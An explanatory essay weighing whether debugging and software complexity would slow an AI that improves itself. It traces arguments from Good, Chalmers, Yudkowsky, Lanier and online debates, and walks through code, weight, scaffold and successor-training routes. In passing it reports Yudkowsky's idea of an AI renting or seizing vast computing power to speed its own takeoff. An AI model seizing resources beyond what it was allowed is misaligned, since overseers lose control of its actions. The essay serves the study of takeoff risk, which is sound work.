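# Would debugging limit the growth of an AI that improves itself?

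## The argument for runaway self-improvement and the debugging objection

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI helps make a better AI, which is then better at making the next one. Some researchers expect it to lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each round of improvement speeds up the next and AI capability grows rapidly. Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that the wish for software that improves itself goes back to the beginnings of computer science. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has recently begun to appear in company reports. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains "RSI" on his weblog as AI systems helping to train their successors, and remarks that OpenAI has begun to use the abbreviation without expanding it.

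Even if an AI could help build better AIs, the work might be slow. Large programs are hard to change because a change in one place breaks something in another. Someone then has to find out what broke and check whether the change was an improvement at all. The debugging bottleneck is the claim that this work would set the pace of self-improvement.

Source code is the text that programmers write to tell a computer what to do. A bug is a fault that makes a program stop running or do something its makers did not intend. Debugging means noticing a fault, tracing it to its cause, repairing it and checking the repair. Repairs need checking because any change to a program can cause a regression, which is a fault in something that worked before.

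A neural network is a program whose source code is fairly short and mostly describes arithmetic. The network takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs the results. What it does depends on its weights, the numbers inside it. Training sets these weights; nobody writes them by hand. A computer runs the network on a huge number of examples, measures how far off each output is, and nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error. A trained network usually sits inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. So a programmer can read some parts of a current AI line by line, but not the weights, which are a very large part of it.

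### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good argued briefly in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that once people have a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He gave a fuller version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to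 tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge keeps this proviso when he quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*.

Good's argument is about design. He goes in one step from a machine that can design a better machine to the better machine itself. That step includes everything an engineer would worry about: building the machine, discovering that it does not work, finding out why, and making sure the repaired version is better.

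The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument with its premises in view. Start with a system more intelligent than its makers, and suppose that every system in the line can create a successor whose intelligence exceeds its own by at least some fixed ratio δ. After *n* rounds, intelligence has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. Most of the weight rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks denying it is perhaps the most promising way to resist. A 10% gain might yield only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. (Compounded, that series levels off about 21% above where it started.)

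But *n* counts rounds, and the argument includes no assumption about how long a round takes. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 rounds, which is less than a year at one round a week and about half a century at one round a year. Whether the growth counts as an "explosion" therefore depends on the generation time, meaning the time from the idea for a change to a checked system that can make the next change. The debugging objection is a claim about generation time.

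Chalmers recognizes that his conclusion, as he derives it, lacks the words "soon after". To restore them, he adds the premise that machines above the human level will run on hardware much faster than ours. He also describes an extreme case, the "speed explosion", which he credits to Ray Solomonoff. In it, computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are programs running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes 24 months, the next 12, then 6, and infinitely many would fit into four years if physics allowed it.

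Faster hardware shortens the thinking in each round of self-improvement, but it may not shorten the wait for a factory to deliver the new chip or for users to come across a fault that testing missed. Chalmers considers many obstacles, including limits to intelligence, diminishing returns, disasters and a lack of motivation to build successors, but he does not include software faults.

### Yudkowsky's version

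The debugging objection responds most directly to Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument. He published it in the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* on 1 December 2008, during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson that was later collected in a book by both men. Yudkowsky argued that steady pressure from natural selection improved our ancestors' brains at a rate that looks roughly linear or mildly accelerating. Human brains then stayed much the same but worked with a growing stock of knowledge, with returns that look exponential or better. Unlike either process, an AI that rewrote its own cognitive algorithms would be improving the thing that does the improving.

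Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total return grows linearly, *y = mt*. If the owner reinvests it, the growth rate depends on the amount already there, *dy/dt = my*, so growth is exponential, *y = e^(mt)*. An AI's feedback loop is deeper than an investor's because the AI improves its own ability to make improvements. Yudkowsky expected that either improvements would fail to yield further improvements and the process would peter out, or it would run away, which he called going "FOOM". Steady growth at something like a human pace would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely.

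In the bond equation, the constant *m* covers everything that makes change slow or risky. The debugging objection amounts to the claim that *m* falls as the system grows larger and more tangled. Yudkowsky disclaimed any quantitative forecast and said that real trajectories would include bottlenecks, so it would be unfair to hold him to the equation. The equation does show where the argument assumes that change is quick and safe.

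In a sequel the next day, about a "hard takeoff", he nearly raised the objection twice. He imagined an AI improving itself so slowly that it needs another fifty years to engineer, implement and refine the changes it already has in mind. His solution was for the AI to rent or seize thousands of times more computing power. Even if ten thousand times the hardware made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would become five. This solution works if most of the fifty years would be spent on computation.

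He also considered the idea that the easy improvements in intelligence come first, after which growing complexity defeats the designer's attempts to change anything. He dismissed this as a curve that someone might make up, and asked why the trouble should start at or below the human level instead of far above it. That is a fair question for anyone who thinks growth will halt, but it has much less force against the weaker claim that each round of improvement will take a year.

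### Lanier's brittleness

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, had devoted much of an essay to the worry about complexity eight years earlier. *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) attacked the belief that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power for a given price, would make software improve as well.

His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. The job had taken an hour ten years earlier and now ran overnight, even though the machine was far more powerful. This was partly because many algorithms need much more than twice the time for a problem twice the size, and partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. He attributed the rest to brittleness, meaning that software "breaks before it bends". As a program grows, old code increasingly dominates it, and more effort goes into small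 incompatibilities between pieces written in different contexts.

Lanier then asked whether software is unwieldy only because humans make mistakes or because of something intrinsic to software. He wrote that no question matters more for the future of mankind if the forecasts of runaway AI have any credibility. He found some support for the second answer in evolution, though he called that support metaphorical. If species are thought of as programs, evolution has only ever changed complex ones very slowly. The changes it makes quickly are small, such as germs becoming resistant to antibiotics within years. He suspected that any layer of a system that can change fast cannot change much, and he directed this point at colleagues who imagined a neural network growing large enough to rewrite the operating system underneath it. He also doubted that replacing human programmers would help, because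 planning ahead for whoever edits the code next is slow and expensive. Human programmers skip it, and he thought non-human ones might too.

"Metaphorical" is about right, because the indexing example concerns how slowly a program runs, not how hard it is to repair, and the essay contains no measurement of how hard a program is to change as it grows. Lanier wavered on how far his claim reached. In 2006, in Cato Unbound's *The Gory Antigora*, he wrote about software "as humans have been able to create it", which leaves room for a better programmer, but an interview, Bohemian's *Jaron Lanier*, attributes to him the flat view that code will never catch up with processing power. His remark in 2000 that humans had given no evidence of being able to write software that could start the process also looks dated, now that an AI company describes its own work in those terms. People remember his "planet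 of helpdesks", where hardware keeps improving, software stays mediocre, and almost everyone alive is kept busy looking after it all.

### The 2008 exchange

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, whom others addressed as Andrew, raised the same worry more specifically. He wrote that you cannot swap pieces of a running program and expect it to work, unless the program is trivial. Replacing an AI's mechanism for retrieving objects, he argued, would probably break the AI unless its makers had built it to be very modular, with few dependencies between parts. He thought early AIs would not be built that way, because highly modular systems run inefficiently. He said an AI modifying itself would go slowly and leave behind "far more dead AIs than live ones". He did not call self-improvement impossible, but he expected a slow takeoff.

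Several people replied that programs can be changed while they run. Programmers have been replacing pieces of live systems since the early days of the language Lisp in the 1950s, and telephone switches and network routers take upgrades without stopping because their owners need them to run continuously. An AI could also restart. On efficiency, one commenter noted that a compiler (the program that turns source code into instructions for the machine) can merge neatly divided code into faster but tangled code when it builds the program, so the version that programmers edit stays tidy.

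These replies are correct, but they mostly miss what is worrying about Andrew's case. Engineers can upgrade a telephone switch while it is running because they designed it for that, wrote the upgrade elsewhere and tested it before installing it. Swapping in a new part is easy, but nobody knows in advance whether it will work with everything else, and finding out takes time. The point about compilers does weaken Andrew's case somewhat, since it removes his reason for thinking that an early AI could not have well-divided code.

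In another reply, someone wrote that an AI that truly understood every line of its own code would not need trial and error. That would answer the objection, since debugging is necessary only when the faults are unknown. However, this argument starts with an AI that already has that understanding, and the dispute is about how much work it takes to get it. A programmer can also understand each line of a program and still fail to predict what a million lines will do together, and a neural network's behavior depends mostly on its learned weights rather than its code.

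Hal Finney, a professional programmer, raised the problem of checking improvements. The post's example of self-improvement was writing a better algorithm for storing, associating and retrieving memories. Finney asked how "better" would be measured, since a new version might store more but retrieve less reliably, or give better answers but take longer. Yudkowsky replied that a reasonably sophisticated AI would have something like an internal economy, with expected value as its currency, so it would have an account of what its memory was for and how much an improvement there was worth. But he conceded that an AI without such insight would find it harder to rewrite itself, and that human programmers would probably dominate its development during that time. This concession matters more now than it did in 2008, because nobody designed the inside of a trained network piece by piece, so nobody,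 including the AI, starts with an account of what each piece is for.

Phil Goetz, another commenter, disputed the claim that growth must either flatline or blow up, saying it was convincing as an intuition only if there was no negative feedback in the process. Yudkowsky asked for an example of such feedback that was not just diminishing returns under another name. He attributed the things that slow human economies, such as bureaucracy, to human stupidity and conflicting incentives, and asked why an AI that met a mechanism of that sort would not just "stomp" on it.

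Debugging may be an example of Goetz's brake, and it would be hard to remove. An organisation can abolish a paperwork rule simply by deciding to, but an AI can reduce its faults only by changing its software or its testing methods, and those changes may introduce new faults. Still, the brake need not be permanent. Refactoring, which means reorganising code to make later changes easier without altering what the code does, might take an AI a lot of work once but save many times that work later.

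### Tomasik's chart

If working on software causes this kind of doubt, experienced programmers should have it more often. Brian Tomasik, a software engineer at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013, tried to find out whether they do. He had leaned towards Yudkowsky's view for years but changed his mind around 2014, as he explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. One of his reasons was that Hanson, drawing on nine years as an AI researcher, had said that the overall architecture of most big systems matters less than getting a lot of detail right.

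Tomasik plotted the known views of 16 people on the speed of takeoff against the number of years each had worked in commercial software. Those who had worked there longer believed less in a fast takeoff.

Readers on the forum LessWrong were unimpressed. The chart covered only sixteen people and left out the reasons for their views. Tomasik acknowledged that he had drawn it on a hunch, with a few salient examples in mind, but said he then added everyone whose view and working years he could determine. He left out Vinge and Ray Kurzweil because he lacked one of the two figures for each. The chart put Elon Musk at the inexperienced end and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel at the experienced end, which one reader thought was the reverse of their records at forecasting engineering projects. Age could also explain the pattern. Among the nine people whose birth years another reader could find quickly,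 the younger ones expected faster takeoffs.

Even a solid correlation would be hard to interpret. Veteran programmers have watched projects overrun for decades and may well have learned something general about complex systems. Or, as one critic argued, they have a vivid sense of how hard software is for humans and no experience of an AI that is better at it, so they extrapolate from the human case. The chart is consistent with both explanations, so it is very weak evidence on whether debugging would limit an AI.

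### Four premises and three conclusions

Lanier, Andrew and Finney each hold a piece of the objection. Assembled, it needs four premises:

1. Further gains in capability require changing a large, complex system.
2. Changes to such a system cause faults, and cause more of them as complexity grows.
3. Finding the faults, and confirming that a change was a gain, takes time that greater intelligence does not remove.
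4. That time is a large enough share of each round to set the pace.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can dispute any of these premises. Gains might come from something simpler than modifying a complicated program, such as the extra hardware in Yudkowsky's sequel. Dividing the code well might keep bugs rare even in a very large system. The commenter who imagined an AI that fully understands its own code was denying premise 3. A weaker objection to that premise is that intelligence shortens the search for bugs but doesn't eliminate it.

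The premise about debugging's share of the work gets the least discussion and probably deserves more. If finding faults and checking take up half of each round of self-improvement, doing everything else instantly makes rounds only twice as fast, but if they take up a twentieth, rounds become twenty times as fast. So a person can agree that debugging is hard and that intelligence will never remove it, and still expect an intelligence explosion because they think debugging takes up a small share of each round.

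The claim that debugging would limit self-improvement is also ambiguous. It can mean that growth is slower than it would otherwise be, that growth does not accelerate, or that growth stops. Growth accelerates, in the sense used here, when each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. Plain exponential growth does not accelerate in this sense, because every doubling takes the same amount of time.

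In the speed explosion, each round doubles the speed. The rounds take 24 months, 12, 6, 3 and so on, and the whole series takes four years. If debugging makes every round three times as long, but debugging time shrinks along with the rest of the work, the rounds take 72 months, 36, 18 and so on. The whole series then takes twelve years, so growth is slower but still explosive.

Suppose instead that debugging adds six months to every round and no successor can reduce that time. The rounds then take 30, 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, getting closer to six months without reaching it. Acceleration fades out, leaving roughly one doubling every six months. Growth is still fast, since ten such doublings take about five years and multiply speed by a thousand.

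Growth would stop only if something worse happened. Repairs might introduce at least as many faults as they remove, so that no version becomes fit to make the next one, or the gains per round might shrink, as in Chalmers's series of halving percentages.

The four premises support slower growth. They would show that growth does not accelerate only if the time in premise 3 had a minimum that no later system could lower, which is a much stronger claim than that intelligence cannot reduce it to zero. Growth would halt only if faults appeared faster than they could be repaired, or if gains ran out, and neither follows from the premises. Andrew predicted only a slow takeoff. Lanier's planet of helpdesks, where upkeep absorbs nearly all effort, comes much closer to a halt.

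## What a self-improving AI would change: code, weights or a successor

The objection's first premise is that further gains in capability require changing a large, complex system. How well this holds depends on what the AI changes. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) summarizes the standard account, in which an AI that could improve itself would do so because more capability helps with almost any goal. Improving "itself" could mean rewriting its source code, editing its weights, rewriting its scaffold, or training a successor, which is a new AI rather than an altered version of the old one.

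These routes differ in what can go wrong, whether the old version survives a bad change, and how long one attempt takes. To compare them, suppose an AI is trying to improve its long-term memory so that it can use what it learned on a job last month.

### Rewriting its own source code

Yudkowsky's argument was about a "seed AI", which LessWrong's wiki article *Recursive Self-Improvement* defines as a system built to gain intelligence mainly by improving itself. Such an AI would understand the purpose and structure of its own program, and could overhaul any part of it while keeping its original goals.

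A seed AI's code would contain an algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. To remember better, the AI would write a new algorithm, install it and restart. A fast programmer might do that in minutes. But the AI would also have to convert all its existing memories to the new format, and other parts of the program may depend on undocumented quirks of the old algorithm. For example, a planning routine might assume that the algorithm always returns the newest memory first. The change also affects the AI's ability to evaluate it, because if the new algorithm loses some memories, the AI may not remember that it ever had them.

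Restarting is not always necessary. A commenter in *Is there a recursive self-improvement hierarchy* thought a program should be able to modify any function outside its "call chain", the functions that are running or waiting for another to finish. A memory algorithm in constant use would often be in the chain, so the AI would probably restart anyway. Source code is small and easy to copy, so the old version survives if the AI saves it first.

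According to the wiki article, neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves because nobody designed them for it. The article says the same of large hand-coded projects such as Cyc, an attempt to write out common-sense knowledge. So a program with readable code is still not a seed AI unless someone built it to be changed.

### Editing the weights

In April 2023, a LessWrong user called DragonGod asked whether recursive self-improvement is relevant to deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that produced today's AIs. DragonGod's answer was "largely no" for the seed-AI kind of self-improvement.

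Careful programmers design software to be well factored, meaning divided into parts with clear jobs and few dependencies. Training is more like a search that keeps whatever lowers the error, and nothing in the procedure rewards dividing the network in this way. DragonGod therefore expected trained networks not to be well factored or modular by default. An AI that searched its own network for a memory routine might not find one. DragonGod thought that even advanced interpretability tools, which are meant to show what the parts of a network do, would not allow the kind of changes a programmer can make to well-written code.

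DragonGod admitted to having no technical understanding of machine learning, and conceded that a much more capable AI might one day sort its own network into parts. But DragonGod argued that such an AI would have become dangerous for other reasons long before then.

One commenter argued that a seed AI's code is fairly simple compared with everything the AI knows, so the AI can improve the code without considering the knowledge. But a neural network's methods and knowledge are mixed in the same weights, so an edit meant for one can damage the other.

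Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, had made a similar argument about brains in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He said he could not find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until he was the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived, because brains are highly interconnected. AIs may be just as interconnected, he said, but a hard takeoff requires some feature that the AI can optimize repeatedly to get better at self-improvement. He added that a trained network can't be tweaked except by retraining it on more data.

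Cegłowski is probably right about the interconnection, but a takeoff does not require the AI to improve the same feature every time. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* describes around thirty sublevels at which an AI might improve, from its hardware to its master algorithm, with diminishing returns at each but gains that could multiply across them. If thirty independent changes each made an AI 10% better, together they would make it about seventeen times better, though in practice the changes may not be independent.

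The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a reply to the talk, arguing that brain surgery is one obvious way humans and AIs might differ. A person who discovers a better way to build neurons probably cannot use it. An AI that discovers how to do its neural network computations with bit shifts instead of multiplications can patch itself, restart and work faster.

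A bit shift moves a number's binary digits along, which is much quicker than multiplying. But a single shift can only multiply by a power of two, so the AI would probably have to round its weights to powers of two. The rounding slightly alters every computation in the network, and someone then has to check that it did no harm. Engineers make similar changes when they store weights with fewer digits or delete the ones that seem to matter least. They can do this without understanding the network, because they apply the same rule to every weight. Such changes mostly make a network faster and cheaper to run, and would not improve its memory.

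Engineers can also change a network's behavior in a chosen direction. Willison quotes an announcement by the AI company Anthropic that it would limit the effectiveness of its model Fable 5 on some work, without telling the user, through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. A steering vector is a list of numbers that engineers add to the network's internal activity while it runs, to push its behavior in one direction without changing the weights. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is extra training that adjusts only a small set of weights.

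So a company was confident enough in deliberate changes of this kind to plan to use them in a product. But those percentages measure how often the interventions apply, not how precisely they work, and the goal was to make the model worse at something, which is easier than making it better. Only one of the three methods changes the weights, and it does so by training them.

An AI might still learn to edit weights directly. One of DragonGod's critics expected AIs to become good at predicting the results of such edits, as they have with protein folding, and then to build new reasoning abilities into the network. DragonGod found this fanciful. Knowing which way to nudge a weight requires the same measurements that training makes, so unless there is a shortcut, editing weights well amounts to a short training run. Nobody in the exchange could show whether a shortcut exists. Another commenter thought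 that even with one, direct editing would lose out in practice to giving a model a tool and training it to use the tool, which would take less computation.

Editing weights directly looks unpromising for an AI that wants a better memory. An edit might insert a particular fact about last month's job, but a general ability to remember such things would need a mechanism that the network may not have. Overwriting some of the weights takes seconds, and the old ones can be restored from a saved file. But a bad edit can be hard to notice because it seldom makes a network crash. The network still produces fluent answers, but some are worse, perhaps on a subject unrelated to memory that nobody thought to test.

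### Rewriting the scaffold

The scaffold is ordinary code, so an AI can change it the way a seed AI would change all of itself. Without altering the network, it could add a searchable file of notes, with instructions to write down what it learned at the end of each job and to check the file before starting the next. A competent programmer could build a simple version in an afternoon, and current AIs write code much faster than people do.

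Changes to an AI's own code can have large effects. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025)* describes an AI that edited its own codebase and raised its score on a sample of programming tasks from 17% to 53%.

An AI that keeps a notes file may retrieve outdated notes, retrieve so many that they crowd out the current task, or trust a mistaken note and repeat an old error. Restoring the previous scaffold is easy, but restoring the previous notes is harder if the AI has spent a week adding to them in a format the old scaffold cannot read, so it has to save the notes along with the scaffold.

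Testing takes longer than any of this. The AI has to check whether it will remember things after a month. It can wait a month, or it can simulate a month of work in a few hours, though the simulation may not resemble the real thing. The delay comes from the goal of lasting memory, so the other three routes would involve it too. An AI trying to improve its arithmetic could test the result in minutes.

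An AI also has less to gain from improving its scaffold than from improving its network. The scaffold can add the right note to the model's context, but recognizing that the note matters still depends on the network. An AI could improve its scaffold many times and end up limited by a network it has not changed.

### Training a successor

The most direct reply to DragonGod was that the argument is about the wrong code. A commenter compared the weights to compiled code. Few programmers improve a program by editing the compiled version; most change the source code and compile it again. For a neural network, the source code is the code that sets out its architecture, collects its data, trains it and runs it. An AI could read and improve all of that, then train a new network.

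This changes the first premise quite a lot, because the code that an AI would have to edit may be fairly short and well factored even if the resulting network is enormous and tangled. To improve its memory, for example, the AI might change the architecture so that the network carries information from one job to the next. Training could then determine how the network uses that information, so nobody would have to find a memory routine among billions of weights.

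But training differs from compiling in two ways that matter for debugging. Compiling usually takes seconds or minutes, while a commenter in the same discussion noted that training runs already took months. A compiler is also supposed to preserve the behavior specified in the source code, such as sorting a list. Training code reveals almost nothing about whether the finished network will remember last month's job, so an AI that avoids the network's complexity while editing the code still has to deal with it when checking the result.

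Cost adds to the delay. One commenter described a scheme in which AIs would propose new designs, train them and let the best ones propose the next. The commenter estimated that each candidate would need at least 130 billion weights and cost more than $2 million per run, and that finding a decent design would take several thousand runs. Three thousand runs would cost at least $6 billion. The commenter concluded that a sudden takeoff could not happen without far more computing power. These are rough guesses from 2023, and AI companies have much bigger budgets now. Developers also test ideas on small networks first, although what works in a small network does not always work in a large one.

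DragonGod also answered that better training code would gain little, because intelligence would grow more slowly than the computing power used, whatever the algorithm. A critic replied that humans learn from far less data and use far less energy than AI systems, so some method must allow large gains. The critic has the stronger argument, at least for a while. Human brains show that there is room for improvement, but not how many failed training runs it would take to achieve it.

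MIRI's reply to Cegłowski mentions another kind of successor. An AI could copy its source code "to very quickly build a 'child' agent". Copying is quick, but a copy is no better than the original. To build a better child, the AI has to change something, and if it changes how the network learns, it has to train the child.

AI companies mostly have in mind an AI that builds its successor. Huang reports in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic defines the term as an AI becoming able to design and develop its own successor autonomously, and stresses that this has not happened yet. A failed attempt would not endanger the old AI, which only has to wait for the result.

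### Improving without modifying anything

An AI can also become more capable without modifying itself, as the philosopher Stuart Armstrong argued in a July 2015 LessWrong post called "Self-improvement without self-modification". An AI without full access to its own code could still improve by modifying only a part of itself, or by creating subagents, which are separate programs that do some of its work. For example, an AI that cannot change its own memory could build another program to store its records and retrieve them when needed.

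People do this all the time. One reply to DragonGod gave the example of 3SAT, a type of puzzle that asks whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together. Human brains are very bad at it and have not improved, but people can now solve far larger puzzles than before because they built computers and wrote programs to solve them. *AI Prospects' The Reality of Recursive Improvement* applies the same idea to AI research as a whole. In this view, AI already improves recursively through thousands of tools that each make some research task easier, rather than through a single mind rewriting itself.

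Armstrong's point answers Cegłowski better than MIRI's does, because a surgeon who cannot operate on his own brain can still buy a better microscope. Armstrong's point also weakens the first premise, because a new tool can be small and simple even if the AI that uses it is large and complex, and the AI can discard a tool that doesn't work.

Using tools doesn't remove the need to debug. The AI will act on the record-keeping program's output, so faults in that program will cause faults in the AI's decisions. And the larger the collection of tools, the more it resembles the large, complex system the AI was trying to avoid changing.

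### Copies and rollback

The most dramatic danger of self-modification is that an AI cripples itself and cannot undo the damage. This was the worry behind the "dead AIs" in the 2008 exchange. On all four routes, the remedy is to keep the old version and return to it if the new one fails, which programmers call rollback. The AI can edit a copy and keep running the original until the copy is shown to work.

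Something outside the altered part must decide when to roll back a change. In *The Autoresearch Pattern*, the blogger lispmeister (2026) describes a loop in which an AI modifies, runs and evaluates a program, then keeps or reverts the change. The AI may edit only one file and may not touch the evaluation code. Restricting it to one file also makes failures easier to trace. If everything can change at once, nobody can tell which change caused an improvement.

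With this arrangement a bad change costs only the time and computing power that went into trying it. That can still be a lot. Suppose an attempt takes a time *b* to build and a time *c* to check, and that a fraction *p* of attempts turn out to be improvements. If the AI makes one attempt at a time, the average time per improvement is

(*b* + *c*) / *p*.

If a scaffold edit takes ten minutes to write and five hours to test, and one edit in ten helps, the AI finds an improvement about every 52 hours. Writing the edits instantly would only cut that to 50 hours. If a successor takes three months to train and one month to test, and half of all successors are better than the AI that made them, an improvement takes eight months on average. These numbers are invented, but they show why saving the old version does little for the pace. It prevents a disaster, but it doesn't shorten the building time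 *b* or the testing time *c*, or raise the success rate *p*.

Besides allowing rollback, copies let the AI test many changes at once. If it tries ten of those scaffold edits side by side, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one good one in a little over five hours. This saves time but doesn't reduce the total amount of testing. It works well for scaffolds, where each attempt takes little computing power. Ten full-sized successors would need ten times the computing power of one, and the AI would still wait four months for the results.

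All of this assumes that the test separates better versions from worse ones. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes agents that edit their own code, test the variants and keep the ones that perform better. It reports that these agents frequently run into an "evaluation ceiling". When the test no longer separates good variants from bad, the AI can still restore any earlier version, but it has no way to choose among them.

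A fault that the test misses can be hard to undo. Suppose the AI adopts a new way of storing memories, makes five more improvements on top of it, and then discovers that the new method has been losing one memory in a thousand. The old version is still on the disk, but going back to it means giving up the five later improvements or adapting each one to the old method and testing it again. Neither option restores the lost memories.

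## Why a change to one part of a program breaks others

Suppose an AI's scaffold keeps notes on past jobs in a list, with the newest at the top. Twenty other parts of the scaffold read the list directly. The planner takes the first note to get the latest news, and the cost estimator reads a price from the third line of each note. The AI then sorts the list by importance so that it can find useful notes sooner. The sorting code is correct and nothing crashes, but the planner, which the AI did not change, begins to act on old news because the first note is no longer always the newest.

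Coupling is the degree to which changing one part of a program forces changes in others. It is high here, because a new order for the list requires a change to the planner, and a new layout for the notes requires a change to the cost estimator. Making those changes is extra work for the AI, and if it overlooks one, it introduces a regression. Coupling is the main reason to believe the objection's second premise, that changes cause more faults as a system grows more complex.

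### Information hiding

The twenty parts could instead call a single function that returns the latest note. Then only that function would depend on the order of the list, so the AI would have one line to correct after sorting the notes.

The computer scientist David Parnas turned this into a general rule, which he called information hiding, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). He advised programmers to start with the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to hide each one inside a module, a separate part of the program. Other modules can use that module only through a few fixed requests, called its interface.

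Parnas's example was a small program that makes an index by forming every rotation of each line of text, repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and then sorting the rotations alphabetically. The obvious design has one module for each step (reading, rotating, sorting, printing), and they all work on the same tables in the computer's memory. In the alternative, one module stores the lines, and the others call it to get the characters they need. Both versions produce the same index. But if the text becomes too long to hold in memory, the programmer has to change every module of the first version and only one module of the second.

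Parnas warned that the second version could run slowly because its modules would call one another constantly. He suggested fixing this with a tool that merges the modules when it builds the program, which a commenter also suggested to Andrew in 2008.

Information hiding helps only with changes that somebody foresaw. If the AI decides to store its confidence with each note, the function that returns the latest note has to return the confidence too, and all twenty parts that use the function may have to change. A self-improving AI would presumably want many changes that its first programmers never considered, so a tidy initial design would not protect it from this problem forever.

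### When repairs cause new faults

Brooks (1974), in *The Mythical Man Month*, estimated that a repair has a 20 to 50% chance of introducing another fault. He had managed the development of OS/360, IBM's operating system of the 1960s, but he gave no data for the figure. He gave two reasons for the risk. First, a fault that looks local often has effects throughout the system, and a programmer who wants to finish quickly repairs the part that is visibly wrong. Second, the person doing the repair usually didn't write the code, and is often a junior programmer or a trainee. The second reason might not apply to an AI that wrote the whole program, but the first would.

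To see how much this matters, suppose each repair causes *r* new faults on average. (This is an illustration, and *r* would not really stay constant.) Repairing *B* faults leaves *rB* new ones, repairing those leaves *r*²*B*, and so on, so the total number of repairs is

*B* + *rB* + *r*²*B* + … = *B*/(1 − *r*).

The table applies this to a program with 1,000 faults. A "wave" means repairing every fault that exists when the wave begins, and the last column shows how many waves it takes until fewer than one fault remains on average.

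| New faults per repair (*r*) | Total repairs | In terms of *B* | Waves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 1.25*B* | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 2*B* | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 10*B* | 66 |
| 1 | no end | no end | no end |

The first two rows cover Brooks's range, and even at his pessimistic figure the number of repairs only doubles. It grows much faster as *r* approaches 1. At *r* = 0.9, nine out of ten repairs fix faults that earlier repairs caused. At *r* = 1, each repair replaces one fault with another.

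An AI could run a thousand copies of itself to repair a thousand faults at once, but the copies cannot repair a fault that does not exist yet, so the waves have to come one after another. If each wave ends with five hours of testing, the testing takes about two days in total at *r* = 0.5 and about two weeks at *r* = 0.9. Brooks wrote that programmers should in theory rerun every old test after each repair, and that in practice they have to come close to this, at great cost.

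Lehman (1980) reported in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* that about 70% of American spending on programs in 1977 went to maintaining them. But maintenance usually includes adding features and adapting programs to new machines, so repairing faults must have taken a smaller share.

### When one change forces another

A similar calculation works for changes that force other changes. Suppose a program has *n* parts, and a change to any part forces a change in each of the *n* − 1 others with probability *p*. Each change then forces (*n* − 1)*p* more on average, sometimes in parts that have already changed once, and each of those can force more again. Counting the first change, the average cascade has

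1/(1 − (*n* − 1)*p*)

changes. In a program with 101 parts, that is 2 changes if *p* is 0.005 and 10 if *p* is 0.009. If *p* is 0.01, the sum has no finite value. A programmer could hardly notice the difference between a probability of 0.9% and one of 1%.

If no part needs to change more than once, the cascade must end, since there are only 101 parts, and the averages just below the threshold are smaller than the formula gives. But well above the threshold, the cascade still covers most of the program. If *p* is 0.02, about 80% of changes set off a cascade through roughly 80% of the parts, so the programmer might as well rewrite the program from scratch.

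Below this threshold, coupling multiplies the work a change requires, perhaps by two or by ten, but the work remains finite. Above it, a small change can turn into a rewrite or a series of changes that never ends. A program can cross the threshold just by growing. If *p* stays at 0.005 while the program grows from 101 parts to 201, the average cascade goes from two changes to an unlimited number. Complexity could therefore halt self-improvement, provided that every new part can affect every old one.

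Good factoring keeps the number of neighbors per part from growing with the program. Suppose each part has ten neighbors, and a change to it forces a change in each neighbor with probability 0.05. Each change then forces half a change on average, so a cascade averages about two changes in total, counting the first. This holds whether the program has a hundred parts or a million, as long as each part still has ten neighbors. The total size of a program therefore matters much less than whether its parts gain neighbors as it grows. In real programs, a few parts usually have a great many neighbors, and changing one of those takes a lot of work in any design.

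The two thresholds also interact, and the one for repairs is reached first. Suppose every change has a 10% chance of introducing a fault. If the average repair takes two changes, *r* is 0.2 and debugging goes well. If it takes ten changes, *r* is 1, and the programmers stop making progress even though each cascade still ends.

### Whether programs get harder to change

The early evidence that programs drift towards these thresholds came from OS/360. Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, calculated the share of modules that programmers had handled in each of 21 releases. Their fitted curve was 0.14 + 0.0012*R*², where *R* is the release number. By that curve, the share rose from about 14% in the first release to 67% in the twenty-first, and it would have reached 100% at about the twenty-seventh. An exponential curve also fit the data, but Belady and Lehman chose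 the quadratic one because it was simpler. Brooks, citing their research, described the number of affected modules as growing exponentially.

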